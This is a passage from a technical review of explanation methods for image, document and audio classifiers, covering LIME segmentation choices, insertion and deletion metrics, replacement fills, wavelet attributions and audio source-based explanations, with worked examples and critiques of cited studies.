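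The surrogate's *R²* is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the weighted sum reproduces. A low value is a useful warning that a cue may span several regions. For the shape detector, with all copies weighted equally, R² is 1 if the shape lies in one region, 0.67 for two, 0.27 for four and 0.01 for ten. But R² only describes the copies used in the fit, most of which are about half hidden, so a high value does not guarantee that the surrogate imitates the model well close to the original image. It also cannot show whether a large region contains effects that cancel.

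*Deletion* hides the regions one by one, starting with the highest score, and averages the model's outputs, including the output for the intact image. A low average is good. For the mole photograph, the output starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.35, 0.20 and 0.19 as the mole, the ruler and the skin are hidden, which gives an average of 0.385. *Insertion* starts from the fully hidden image and restores the regions in the same order, so a high average is good. The outputs are 0.19, 0.54, 0.79 and 0.80, with an average of 0.58.

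Both tests use only the order of the scores, so raising the ruler's score from 0.20 to 0.39, just below the mole's 0.40, would not change either result. Deletion also gives a better score for any change that confuses the model. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that deletion favours models that use few features, because their output drops sooner, however faithful the explanation is. Insertion depends heavily on the model's output for an almost empty image.

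The replacement value affects both results. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) note that changing this value can change how insertion and deletion each rank explanations. They therefore use the difference between the two scores, which earlier work found more reliable. For the mole photograph, the difference is 0.195. Like the other checks, it doesn't measure whether a person can understand the regions.

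### Superpixels and text boxes on scanned documents

Telnoff and colleagues applied all four checks to LIME explanations of document images. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 320,000 scanned pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection with 16 categories such as letters, emails and invoices. They then explained its predictions for test pages from the invoice, budget and form categories, which it often confused. They used black as the replacement value and no penalty in the regression.

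They compared quickshift and SLIC against text boxes, a plain grid, and combinations that kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page into a grid.

| Regions | Rank consistency | Surrogate R² | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
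| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone had the best insertion and deletion scores and came second on the other two checks. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should follow the structure of the document.

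The rows also differ in their number of regions, which complicates this conclusion. The plain grid has 16 regions, whereas SLIC produced at least 71 on one page. The grid ignores the text and still has the highest consistency. In the last four rows, the text boxes stay the same while the grid becomes finer, and consistency falls from 0.843 to 0.615. Much of the consistency of text boxes may therefore come from having few scores to estimate. Insertion and deletion are better evidence that regions should follow the text, since text boxes do clearly better than the plain grid on both.

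Scores for text boxes depend heavily on how the background is treated. When Telnoff and colleagues added the part of the page outside the boxes as a single extra region, insertion dropped from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359. Some of the advantage of text boxes may therefore come from leaving the background out of the test.

Quickshift's results illustrate the weakness of the deletion score. Its ranking of regions varied greatly from run to run, and restoring its top regions barely recovered the prediction, yet it had a better deletion score than the plain grid. Covering parts of a page with irregular black patches probably lowers the classifier's confidence regardless of which regions are covered first.

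The article does not give the number of pages or repeated runs used to calculate these averages. The results varied widely between pages, with a standard deviation of 0.303 for the insertion score of text boxes. The study also covers only one network.

### The identification codes

The most practical result concerns a known flaw in RVL-CDIP: many pages carry an identification code specific to their category. According to Telnoff and colleagues, earlier studies found that networks rely on these codes for 25–50% of predictions and lose accuracy when the codes are obscured. A good explanation should reveal this reliance.

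Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC regions, it ranked the code in the top five on only 5 of those 15. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so someone looking at the usual five highlighted regions would have missed it.

They attribute this to the size of the superpixels, which merged the small code with the paper around it. Superpixels that split the code would also lower its rank, as they did for the shape detector. The comparison is incomplete because it covers only the 15 pages where text boxes had already found the code, with no matching count of pages where SLIC ranked it highly and text boxes did not. Covering only the code on all 60 pages and rerunning the classifier would have shown on which pages the code affected the prediction.

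### Segmentation against scoring method on photographs

Pihlgren and Främling tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, which took nearly a billion model runs. Their grid had 49 squares and they started SLIC with 49 centres, which largely removes the difference in the number of regions that affects the document study.

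They measured the difference between insertion and deletion, in percentage points. With the grid, four scoring methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, averaged between 14.6 and 15.8 points. With SLIC, the same methods averaged between 17.1 and 18.0. Switching to SLIC raised the result by 2.2 to 2.9 points, whereas the methods differed from each other by at most 1.2 with the same segmentation. Comparing LIME with another method can therefore be misleading if each uses its own segmentation.

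SLIC did worse than the plain grid on three of the four checks for documents, where the layout often doesn't follow changes in colour. It is the better choice for photographs, because the edges of objects usually coincide with colour changes.

The scoring method matters much more when there are few copies. With 50 random copies, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored 6.8 points, while two simpler methods that compare average outputs scored 16.0. The regression was estimating 49 scores and an intercept from 50 outputs. With 400 copies, LIME reached 24.1 points and was slightly ahead. Averaging is therefore a better choice than regression for a user who can run the model only a few dozen times.

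Their sampling results also suggest that the advice to include nearly complete and nearly empty copies does not always apply. Kernel SHAP normally starts with the most extreme copies and works inwards. With 400 copies, it scored 17.3 points this way and 22.3 when it used LIME's coin tosses instead. The two findings are compatible, because Rashid and colleagues spread their copies over the whole range and their worst cases had up to 200 regions. With about 50 regions, coin tosses seem to be enough.

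Pihlgren and Främling gained another 1.6 to 2.1 points with the grid and 0.5 to 0.8 with SLIC by fading each hidden region towards its edges. Each pixel then receives an average of the scores of nearby regions, weighted by how strongly each region's fading mask covered it. The extra detail is interpolated, so a smooth map can look more precise than the measurements behind it.

### Parts that only work together

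All the methods so far give each unit one score and add up the scores. You and colleagues argue that this must fail for single features that are, in their word, "correlated". Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two pixels are both bright. Either pixel alone gives 0, so each should score 0, but together they give 1, so their scores should add up to 1. No two scores can do both. A single score of 1 for the group of both pixels describes the model exactly.

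Their proof covers larger models of this kind, which multiply features together and add the products. For a sum of two products that share some features, scores for single features always leave some error, while one group per product can reduce the error to zero. Single scores fail here because the features act jointly. If a model only adds two pixels, single scores describe it perfectly, even if the pixels are strongly correlated in the data.

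You et al. also find that the smallest possible total error, summed over all possible subsets of features, grows exponentially with the number of features. But the number of subsets doubles with each new feature, so this growth doesn't show that the scores get worse for a typical subset.

The argument supports regions only if the pixels that act together lie in the same region. An eye and a beak may matter jointly while being far apart, and one pixel can belong to two such groups. Superpixels and grids allow neither. Sum-of-Parts, a method from You et al., learns the groups instead. For each image, one network proposes up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image's patches. The patches in a group may be scattered, and groups may overlap. The original classifier makes a prediction from each group alone. A second network gives the groups weights, many of them zero, and the weighted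 predictions add up to the final output.

They also tested whether the shapes of the groups reveal the class, as L2X's choice of pixel did. A network given only the shapes predicted the class with 0.1% accuracy, which is no better than chance. For groups derived from one gradient-based method, the accuracy was 13.4%.

The group contributions add up to the output of Sum-of-Parts by design, so the explanation is exactly faithful to that model, but not to the classifier it was built from. On the ImageNet-S photographs, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the original classifier. The 14 alternatives tested all had higher error rates than Sum-of-Parts. They included versions of LIME and SHAP that classified each image from its top-scoring fifth. Explaining a prediction the original classifier has already made still requires a method like LIME.

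## Local averages as replacement values and as units of explanation

By default, LIME hides a region of an image by filling it with the region's mean colour. This is less conspicuous than a black patch, but it preserves the region's average brightness. If the model uses only the average, hiding the region doesn't change the output, so the region scores 0 even though the prediction depended on it.

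### What mean fill leaves in place

Garreau and Mardaoui's result for a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵤxᵤ, covers any replacement value as well as black. Let rᵤ be the replacement value, or *fill*, of pixel u. With enough random copies, LIME's score for a region J is

β_J = Σ wᵤ(xᵤ − rᵤ), summed over the pixels u in J.

LIME's width ν does not appear in the formula, and sampling more copies only brings LIME's score closer to the same number. Hiding only that region also gives this number, as does the Shapley value, because the regions contribute independently in a linear model. Once the regions are chosen, the fill is the only setting that affects the scores.

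A patch of four pixels has the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 from left to right, with a mean of 0.5. A *brightness model* gives every pixel a weight of 1, so it outputs 2.0. The patch's score is the drop in output when its pixels are replaced. With black fill (0), the score is 2.0. With mean fill, it is −0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0. Mean fill therefore makes the patch seem to have no effect on the output, even though the output depends only on the patch's average.

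A *right-half model* has the weights 0, 0, 1, 1 and outputs 1.4. Black fill gives the patch a score of 1.4, and mean fill gives it 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The mean-fill score captures part of the effect because the right half is brighter than the patch as a whole.

Black fill fails in the opposite case, when a region is already black. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a handwritten digit, using a linear model with its largest weights in the lower right corner. One region in that corner contained only black pixels, so replacing them with black changed nothing, and LIME gave the region a score of 0.

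When a model uses thresholds, mean fill can give a score of 0 to a patch that the output depends on. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if the two right-hand pixels are both brighter than 0.4. Mean fill sets them to 0.5 and the detector still outputs 1, so the patch scores 0. Black fill would give the patch a score of 1.

The formula also explains why summed integrated gradients resemble LIME's scores. Garreau and Mardaoui approximate a non-linear model by a linear one whose weights are the path-averaged gradients gᵤ. Putting these weights into the formula gives Σ(xᵤ − rᵤ)gᵤ, which is the sum of the integrated gradients in the region.

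Averaging the gradients along the path matters because the gradient at the image itself can be close to zero when a network is very confident. Suppose a model's output rises in proportion to the patch's average until the average reaches 0.4, then stays at 1. At the actual average of 0.5, the gradient is 0. On the path from a black patch, the gradient with respect to the average is 2.5 for the first 80% of the way and 0 afterwards, so its mean is 2. Multiplying this by the change of 0.5 gives the right score, 1. On the path from a mean-coloured patch, the average never changes and the score is 0, so integrated gradients have the same weakness as LIME when they start from a mean fill. They also fail on random forests, which combine many decision trees, because a forest's output changes only in jumps. Its gradient is zero everywhere else, so every region scores 0.

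### Scoring the average and the differences

The average can instead be a unit of explanation with its own score. The *Haar wavelet transform* allows this by rewriting pixels as averages and differences at several scales.

The transform first groups the patch's pixels into neighbouring pairs. The left pair has an average of 0.3 and the right pair 0.7, and each pixel lies 0.1 from its pair's average. The two averages are then treated as a pair. Their average is 0.5, and each lies 0.2 from it. The transform keeps four numbers, or *coefficients*: the overall average (0.5), one coarse difference (0.2) and two fine differences (0.1 each). These are enough to rebuild the patch. For example, the third pixel is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6.

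A simple attribution score for a coefficient is its value times the gradient of the output with respect to it. Raising the average by a small amount raises all four pixels by that amount, so in the brightness model the average has a gradient of 4 and scores 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. Raising a difference raises some pixels and lowers others equally, so the differences score 0. In the right-half model, the average has a gradient of 2 and scores 1.0. The coarse difference also has a gradient of 2 and scores 0.4, while the fine differences score 0. Software usually multiplies the coefficients by constants such as √2, but this divides the gradients by the same constants, so the scores don't change.

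| Score | Brightness model | Right-half model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Coarse difference | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fine differences | 0 | 0 |
| Whole patch, black fill | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Whole patch, mean fill | 0 | 0.4 |

For a linear model, the black-fill score is the sum of all the coefficient scores, and the mean-fill score is the same sum without the average's score. Mean fill can therefore suit a reader who has already seen how bright the patch is, like the second reader in the earlier four-pixel example, because a score for brightness would tell them nothing new. But a reader who takes the mean-fill score as the patch's whole contribution will be wrong about the brightness model. In non-linear models, the split between average and pattern is no longer exact, because the effect of a pattern can depend on the average.

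### The Wavelet Attribution Method

For an image, the Haar transform reduces each two-by-two block of pixels to its average and three differences (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), then repeats the procedure on the averages. Each resulting coefficient describes one place at one scale, so an explanation made of coefficients can separate the outline of an animal's ear from the fur inside it, even though the two overlap in the image.

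Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, turn this into an explanation method called WAM, the Wavelet Attribution Method. Write z = W(x) for the coefficients of an input x, and W⁻¹ for the inverse transform that rebuilds the input. The basic WAM score is the size of the gradient of the output for class c with respect to the coefficients:

|∂f_c(W⁻¹(z)) / ∂z|

Raw gradients are noisy, so there are two smoother versions. WAM-SG adds random noise δᵢ to the input n times, transforms each noisy copy into coefficients z̃ᵢ = W(x + δᵢ), and averages the gradients:

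(1/n) Σ ∂f_c(W⁻¹(z̃ᵢ)) / ∂z̃ᵢ

WAM-IG applies integrated gradients to the coefficients. It starts from a set of baseline coefficients z₀, usually all zero:

(z − z₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(W⁻¹(z₀ + α(z − z₀))) / ∂z dα

For a linear model and a zero baseline, WAM-IG gives the scores in the table above. In general, its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Kasmi and colleagues prove this only for smooth wavelets, which do not include Haar. The smoothness condition seems unnecessary, since the inverse transform is a weighted sum of the coefficients for any wavelet, and the Haar scores for the patch do add up to 2.0 and 1.4.

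Haar differences correspond to sudden changes such as edges. Other wavelets replace the plain average with weighted averages over overlapping stretches. Daubechies wavelets pick out smoother patterns and fine textures, and biorthogonal wavelets suit curves and contours. Whether an explanation refers to an "edge" or a "texture" therefore depends partly on the wavelet the user chose.

Kasmi and colleagues illustrate the value of scales with two aerial photographs of the same solar panel. A classifier recognised the panel in the first but missed it in the second, and a map of important pixels did little to explain why. The wavelet scores showed that the classifier had relied on noise at the finest scale, and that this noise was absent from the second photograph. Where each pixel covers 20 cm of ground, the finest scale corresponds to details of 20 to 40 cm.

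WAM has three forerunners. CartoonX (2022) and ShearletX (2023) both extend Meaningful Perturbation, which learns a mask that blurs a small part of an image to lower the model's output. CartoonX learns the mask over wavelets and ShearletX over shearlets, a related set of functions, so an explanation can contain edges and textures as well as places. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) presents the third, WCAM. It lays a grid of 28 by 28 cells over the image's wavelet transform, weakens cells in many combinations, rebuilds the image each time and reruns the model. A cell's score is the share of the output's variance that it accounts for, alone or together with other cells. WCAM needs no gradients, but even a small design with ten samples takes 7,860 model runs.

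### How well WAM did on images, volumes and audio

Kasmi and colleagues compared WAM with other gradient-based methods on photographs, volumes (three-dimensional medical images) and recordings of everyday sounds. The main measure was the insertion score minus the deletion score. Each row of the table shows the better of WAM's two versions and the best of the other methods.

| Data and network | WAM | Best other method |
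|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet | 0.438 | 0.184 |
| ImageNet photographs, EfficientNet | 0.370 | 0.061 |
| Adrenal gland volumes, 3D Former | 0.106 | −0.004 |
| Adrenal gland volumes, ResNet3D | −0.224 | 0.115 |
| Blood vessel volumes, ResNet3D | −0.054 | 0.137 |
| ESC-50 sound clips | 0.197 | 0.220 |
| SONYC-UST street sounds | −0.075 | 0.151 |

WAM's lead on photographs is large and held for all four networks tested, but much of it may come from the units. Kasmi and colleagues extended insertion and deletion to wavelet coefficients, so the test apparently hid and restored coefficients for WAM but pixels for the pixel methods. Restoring a few coarse coefficients brings back a blurred version of the whole photograph, whereas restoring the same number of pixels brings back scattered dots. A classifier will recognise the blurred photograph sooner, even if the scores are poor. Comparing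 WAM's order with a simple coarse-to-fine order would have shown how much the scores contribute.

Two other results, both using μ-Fidelity, support this suspicion. μ-Fidelity is the correlation, over random sets of units, between a set's total score and the drop in output when the set is hidden. Averaged over the four networks, it was 0.213 for WAM-SG and 0.171 for WAM-IG, compared with 0.228 for ordinary integrated gradients. In the earlier work on WCAM, the method had a μ-Fidelity of 0.191 on a ResNet, higher than all seven existing methods in the comparison. The figure fell to −0.037 when WCAM's scores were added up across scales to give an ordinary map of places.

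On volumes, WAM had the best difference in four of the seven combinations of dataset and network, but in two of those four the difference was negative, meaning that the output was lower when the model received the highest-scoring coefficients than when they were removed. With ResNet3D on the adrenal gland volumes, WAM did worse than every other method tested.

For audio, WAM works directly on the waveform. In a test on 400 ESC-50 clips, a classifier given only the part of a clip that WAM-SG had highlighted chose the same class as for the full clip in 71.8% of cases. The figure was 51.7% for GradCAM, which scores areas by the activity of a network's internal layers, and 22.0% for integrated gradients. WAM-SG also had the best insertion score, 0.449, but its deletion score of 0.252 was far worse than the 0.047 of integrated gradients. Repeated evidence within a clip could explain this pattern.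 If a bird calls several times, one call can be enough to identify it, and the classifier can still recognise it from the other calls when that one is removed.

As a result, integrated gradients scored higher on the difference. The article gives their difference as 0.264, although the two scores it reports differ by 0.220. On the street sounds, WAM's difference was negative, but the highlighted part alone preserved the class in up to 88.2% of cases, more than for any other method. The choice of units also matters. When Kasmi and colleagues computed WAM-SG from a spectrogram, a picture of frequency over time, its difference on ESC-50 fell from 0.197 to 0.009.

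Kasmi and colleagues also mixed a crow's call with white noise of equal power. The classifier still recognised the crow, and a recording rebuilt from the highest-scoring coefficients contained the calls with almost none of the noise. This is one example, and they warn that picking out the top coefficients in this way is not suitable for producing explanations that people can listen to.

Switching between Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets left WAM's insertion and deletion scores for images and volumes identical to eight decimal places. This is surprising, because the three wavelets rebuild the same image from the full set of coefficients but should rebuild different images from a partial set. The wavelet setting may have had no effect in that test. Kasmi and colleagues also reset a trained network's layers to their initial values one after another. WAM's scores changed, as they should,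 but WAM-IG's changed less than WAM-SG's, because even untrained networks favour coarse scales. A high score for a coarse average is therefore weak evidence of something the model learned, unless it exceeds the score from an untrained copy.

### Six fills for the same patch

Most users will still explain a prediction by hiding regions, so they must choose a fill. Filling a region compares it with something else that could have been there, and the linear-model formula shows how much that comparison matters. In this table, the grey is an assumed average for the training data, the blur averages each pixel with its neighbours (repeating the end pixels at the edges), and the generated background is assumed to be 0.3.

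| Fill | Question the score answers | Brightness model | Right-half model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | What does the patch add compared with darkness? | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| White (1) | What does it add compared with full brightness? | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Grey (0.45) | What does it add compared with a typical pixel? | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Its own mean (0.5) | What does its pattern add to its average? | 0 | 0.4 |
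| Blur | What does its finest detail add? | 0 | 0.07 |
| Generated background (0.3) | What does it add compared with what would probably be there instead? | 0.8 | 0.8 |

All twelve scores are correct. Switching the replacement value from black to white reverses their sign, so a map that colours supporting regions green and opposing ones red would swap the two colours. People call both grey and the region's own mean "the mean", which makes them easy to confuse. Grey is the same colour for all images, while the region's own mean changes from region to region.

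Experiments are needed to find out how much information a fill removes from a real photograph. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs in four different ways. A classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the originals still identified the right species in 26.4% of the photographs when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was covered with grey, 8.9% when it was replaced with background from an inpainter (a network trained to fill gaps in images), and 4.4% when it was covered with random noise. Blur, grey and noise all left the bird's outline visible. A classifier can fail because a fill makes the picture strange, as well as because it removes information, so the low figure for noise doesn't show that noise is the best fill.

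### When the fill itself changes the prediction

Hiding part of an image is meant only to remove information. In one example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a classifier gave a photograph a probability of 0.832 of showing a freight car. Covering part of the car with grey lowered this to 0.391, while leaving the car visible and greying out parts of the background lowered it to 0.003. The second drop was probably larger because the classifier had not been trained on images of freight cars surrounded by grey fragments, rather than because the background mattered more than the car.

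They found the same distortion in LIME's copies. Across 200 photographs with 500 copies each, the classifier assigned about a fifth of the grey-masked copies to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a type of mushroom. The probability of the original class was often near zero whichever regions were hidden, so the scores changed with the random seed. With inpainted copies, the predicted classes were spread almost evenly and the scores were more stable. LIME's deletion score also improved, from 0.136 to 0.117, even though the deletion test replaced pixels with grey instead of inpainting them.

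In medical images, the shift can go in one direction. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier labelled "tumour". Black patches over irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still in view. They measure such *missingness bias* by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and on partly hidden images:

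D = Σ q(c) ln[q(c) / p(c)], summed over the classes c

p(c) is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share after random hiding. If a model calls 50% of the intact scans and 80% of the partly hidden scans healthy, D is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats. D needs careful interpretation because "healthy" is a reasonable answer for a scan whose tumour is hidden. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also avoided hiding the central patches most likely to contain the tumour, and the shift remained.

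Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its class scores s with a linear layer, As + b. They choose A and b so that the corrected prediction on a partly hidden image matches the original prediction on the intact one. The layer has six parameters for two classes and doesn't require access to the model's internals. On the brain scans, the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the model's confidence better after the correction, although the LIME and SHAP scores then describe the model and its correction together. The training target is the intact prediction even when the tumour is hidden, so the layer may also suppress changes that an explanation ought to show.

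Generated fills avoid most of the strangeness but introduce other errors. The inpainter in Agarwal and Nguyen's work replaced a bird with background well, but when it had to generate the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, using the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If someone hides the snow, the inpainter fills the gap with more snow because the scene is snowy. The classifier's output stays high, so the snow appears not to matter.

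For medical scans, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends a *counterfactual* fill, a realistic scan close to the original for which the model's output for the disease is near zero. Black, blurred and noisy images don't qualify because they don't look like real scans. With a good counterfactual, the score shows what separates this scan from its closest healthy version, which is close to what a doctor would ask. If the counterfactual is poor, the explanation could instead highlight other changes the generator made.

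### Testing a score by changing the fill

The fill affects comparisons between explanation methods as well as single explanations. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the fill. They prove that this happens even for linear models. If one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.2, and another has weight 1 and value 0.8, setting each to black changes the output by 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. But the same random noise changes the output three times as much when it is added to the first pixel. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value therefore score best with black fill, and plain gradients score best with noise.

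Insertion rankings were more stable across 11 fills, but this was because, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Methods therefore scored well mostly by making the picture recognisable quickly. None of the existing fills removed information well while keeping the images realistic.

Picard and colleagues propose making a fill for each model by optimising an image until the activity entering the network's last layer is zero. This fill balanced the two properties better than the other fills did. But they measured both properties through the network's own activity and outputs, which gives an advantage to a fill optimised on that activity.

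No fill is neutral, so any important score is worth testing with several. The first check is to run the model on an image of only the fill. Picard and colleagues found that networks assigned a class with high confidence to most of the fills they tried, and a fill that is assigned a class will raise or lower the output wherever it appears. The second check is to cover an area that should not matter, such as a corner of the background. If the output changes about as much as it does when the region of interest is covered, the fill is probably responsible.

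The next test scores the region twice, filling it first with its own mean and then with a colour that has a different average, such as that of its surroundings. If the two scores agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the region's brightness or colour. A large gap suggests that the average matters or that one of the fills has disturbed the model, and the first two tests help to distinguish these possibilities.

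In the invented photograph, covering the mole with nearby skin colour gave it a score of 0.45. Suppose that covering it with its own mean colour lowers the probability only from 0.80 to 0.70. This score of 0.10 means that the pattern inside the mole adds little, because a flat dark shape keeps most of the probability. It does not mean that the mole hardly matters. The flat shape still has the mole's outline, so we cannot tell from these two fills whether the network relies on the darkness or the border. Lightening the mole without changing its shape would separate the two, and the result would still look like a photograph of skin.

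## Segments, frequency bands and sound sources in audio and time series

A microphone that takes 16,000 samples a second turns a five-second recording into 80,000 features. Each sample lasts a sixteenth of a millisecond, so nobody would hear the difference if one went missing. Its value also depends on when the recording happened to start. In a pure tone of 2,000 Hz (cycles per second), one cycle takes eight samples:

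0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71

Starting a recording of a 2,000 Hz tone a quarter of a millisecond later reverses the sign of every non-zero sample, although the tone sounds the same. Explanations of predictions about sound therefore need units larger than single samples, such as 50-millisecond segments, which each hold 800 samples at a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz.

### Energy in place of the average

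The eight samples average 0, and they would still average 0 if the tone were ten times louder. Their squares are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.5. This mean squared amplitude is the *energy* of the tone. For a tone of amplitude A, the energy is A²/2, so doubling the amplitude quadruples the energy.

An explanation can also show how much of the segment's energy lies in each frequency band. Suppose the segment contains a second tone of 500 Hz with an amplitude of 0.5 and therefore an energy of 0.125. Both tones complete a whole number of cycles in 50 milliseconds, so their energies add up to 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.

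Energy loses detail, like the average brightness of a patch. If the segment is silent except for one cycle of the 2,000 Hz tone, its energy is 4/800 = 0.005. A faint tone of amplitude 0.1 that fills the segment has the same energy, but a listener hears the single cycle as a click and the faint tone as a whistle.

Filling an image region with its mean preserves the region's average brightness. But a waveform's average is zero, so filling a segment with the mean produces silence. This removes all the segment's energy, though the abrupt edges can add clicks.

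### What a listener can make of segments, bands and patches

*Time segments* are the easiest unit to present, because a person can play them as recorded. They show when the evidence occurred but cannot separate a bird from traffic heard at the same time. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, compared several methods by checking their segments against annotations of when the target sound occurred, and some explanations were close to perfect by this measure. The annotations don't show which sounds the classifier used, however, so a faithful explanation will score badly if the classifier recognises barking by the hum of a kennel.

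For speech recognition, *Listening with Attention* (2026) applies insertion and deletion to short time frames and measures how transcription accuracy changes. It treats the results as supporting evidence, but not proof, that the highlighted frames are sufficient.

*Frequency bands* suit engineers, who can often relate a frequency to the speed of a rotating part. Other listeners will struggle to name what they hear between 1,600 and 3,200 Hz, since a single voice spreads over many bands. A band's score for the whole recording also doesn't show when the sound occurred.

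*Time-frequency patches* are rectangles cut from a spectrogram, so they narrow down both the time and the frequency. A patch played alone is a short, filtered fragment that may be hard to recognise. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) point out in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* that a harmonic sound does not form one connected area in a spectrogram, and that several sounds can overlap in the same place.

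A patch can also look convincing without being the cause of the prediction. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) tested LIME on a network that detects singing. They divided 1.6 seconds of spectrogram into 20 patches, five along time and four along frequency. They drew shapes on the spectrogram until the network wrongly detected singing, and LIME highlighted the drawings.

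LIME did much worse when the cause was hard to notice. Praher and colleagues made slight changes to the recordings that reversed the network's prediction, then kept only the changes inside LIME's top three patches. These alone reversed the prediction in only 21–53% of cases. The original changes could affect all 20 patches, so three may have been too few. But in a stricter test that altered a single patch, LIME ranked that patch first for fewer than half of the excerpts. The surrogate's R² was only slightly higher when LIME was right, so users could not have relied on it to identify the wrong explanations.

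### audioLIME: switching instruments on and off

*Separated sources* are the individual sounds in a mixture, such as the vocals and the drums. A listener can recognise and name them. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *audioLIME*, use them as units in four steps:

1. Run a source separator on the recording. If timing matters, cut each source into segments too, so that four sources and three segments give 12 units.
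2. Make new recordings by adding together different selections of these units.
3. Run the model on each new recording and fit a surrogate to the outputs, as LIME does for image regions.
4. Play the units with the highest scores.

With five sources and no time segments, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible mixtures. The model can process all of them, which avoids the random variation that makes LIME's scores unstable.

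Haunschmid and colleagues tested audioLIME on 100 songs and two networks that assign tags such as "rock" and "electronic". Both networks reproduced their original tag more often when given only audioLIME's top-scoring units than when given only the top spectrogram patches. The patches may have been at a disadvantage because the two methods used different units. The top-scoring units also did better than units chosen at random from those with positive audioLIME scores, which is a fairer comparison.

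In the longer study, Haunschmid and colleagues planted a known cause for the networks' predictions. They trained networks to tell guitar from piano, using music in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. In one version, accuracy was 99.9% on test music with the same pattern and 12.6% when the drums accompanied the piano instead. For the piano recordings that the networks classified as guitar, audioLIME ranked the drums first in at least 99.4% of cases. On untrained networks, the top-ranked source varied at random, as it should.

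The drums were an unusually strong cue, so this test provides little evidence about subtler ones. Explanations by sound source are also coarse. When Haunschmid and colleagues explained the tag "hip-hop" for 478 snippets from six songs, the vocals contributed most, but it was impossible to tell from the scores whether the network used their rhythm, pitch or words.

### L-MAC: a learned mask over the spectrogram

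*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) presents L-MAC, which trains a second network, the decoder, to choose which parts of the spectrogram to keep. L-MAC does not need a fixed list of instruments, and it is designed to work even when the classifier reads a compressed spectrogram that cannot be turned back into sound.

The decoder takes the activity of the classifier's internal layers and produces a mask M over the full linear spectrogram X, with values near 1 for the parts to keep and near 0 for the rest. The classifier f then processes both the kept part, M⊙X, and the remainder, (1−M)⊙X, where ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. Training minimises

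λ_in L(f(M⊙X), y) − λ_out L(f((1−M)⊙X), y) + R(M)

Here y is the class the classifier originally predicted, and L is minus the logarithm of the probability it now gives to y. Using y instead of the true label prevents the true label from leaking into the explanation. The first term rewards a kept part that preserves the prediction, and the second rewards a remainder that does not.

The last term, R(M), penalises large masks. Without it, the decoder could learn to return every recording unchanged. Suppose both λ weights are 1, and the classifier gives y a probability of 0.9 for the kept part and 0.2 for the remainder. The first two terms add up to 0.11 − 1.61 = −1.50. If the mask keeps the whole recording, the remainder is silence. If the probabilities are then 0.95 and 0.02, the sum is 0.05 − 3.91 = −3.86, which is lower and therefore better.

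Turning the masked spectrogram back into sound requires the *phase* of each frequency, meaning where its wave is in its cycle. L-MAC reuses the phases from the original recording.

Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on ESC-50, a dataset of everyday sounds. In recordings that mixed two clips, the classifier gave the part L-MAC kept the same class as the full recording 81% of the time. The figure was 35% for Listen to Interpret, an earlier method that rebuilds sounds from learned components.

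This test is informative only alongside the size of the mask, since a mask that keeps the whole clip scores 100%. In clips with added white noise, L-MAC's mask had an average value of 0.06 and preserved the class 86% of the time. GradCAM's mask averaged 0.18 and preserved the class 51% of the time.

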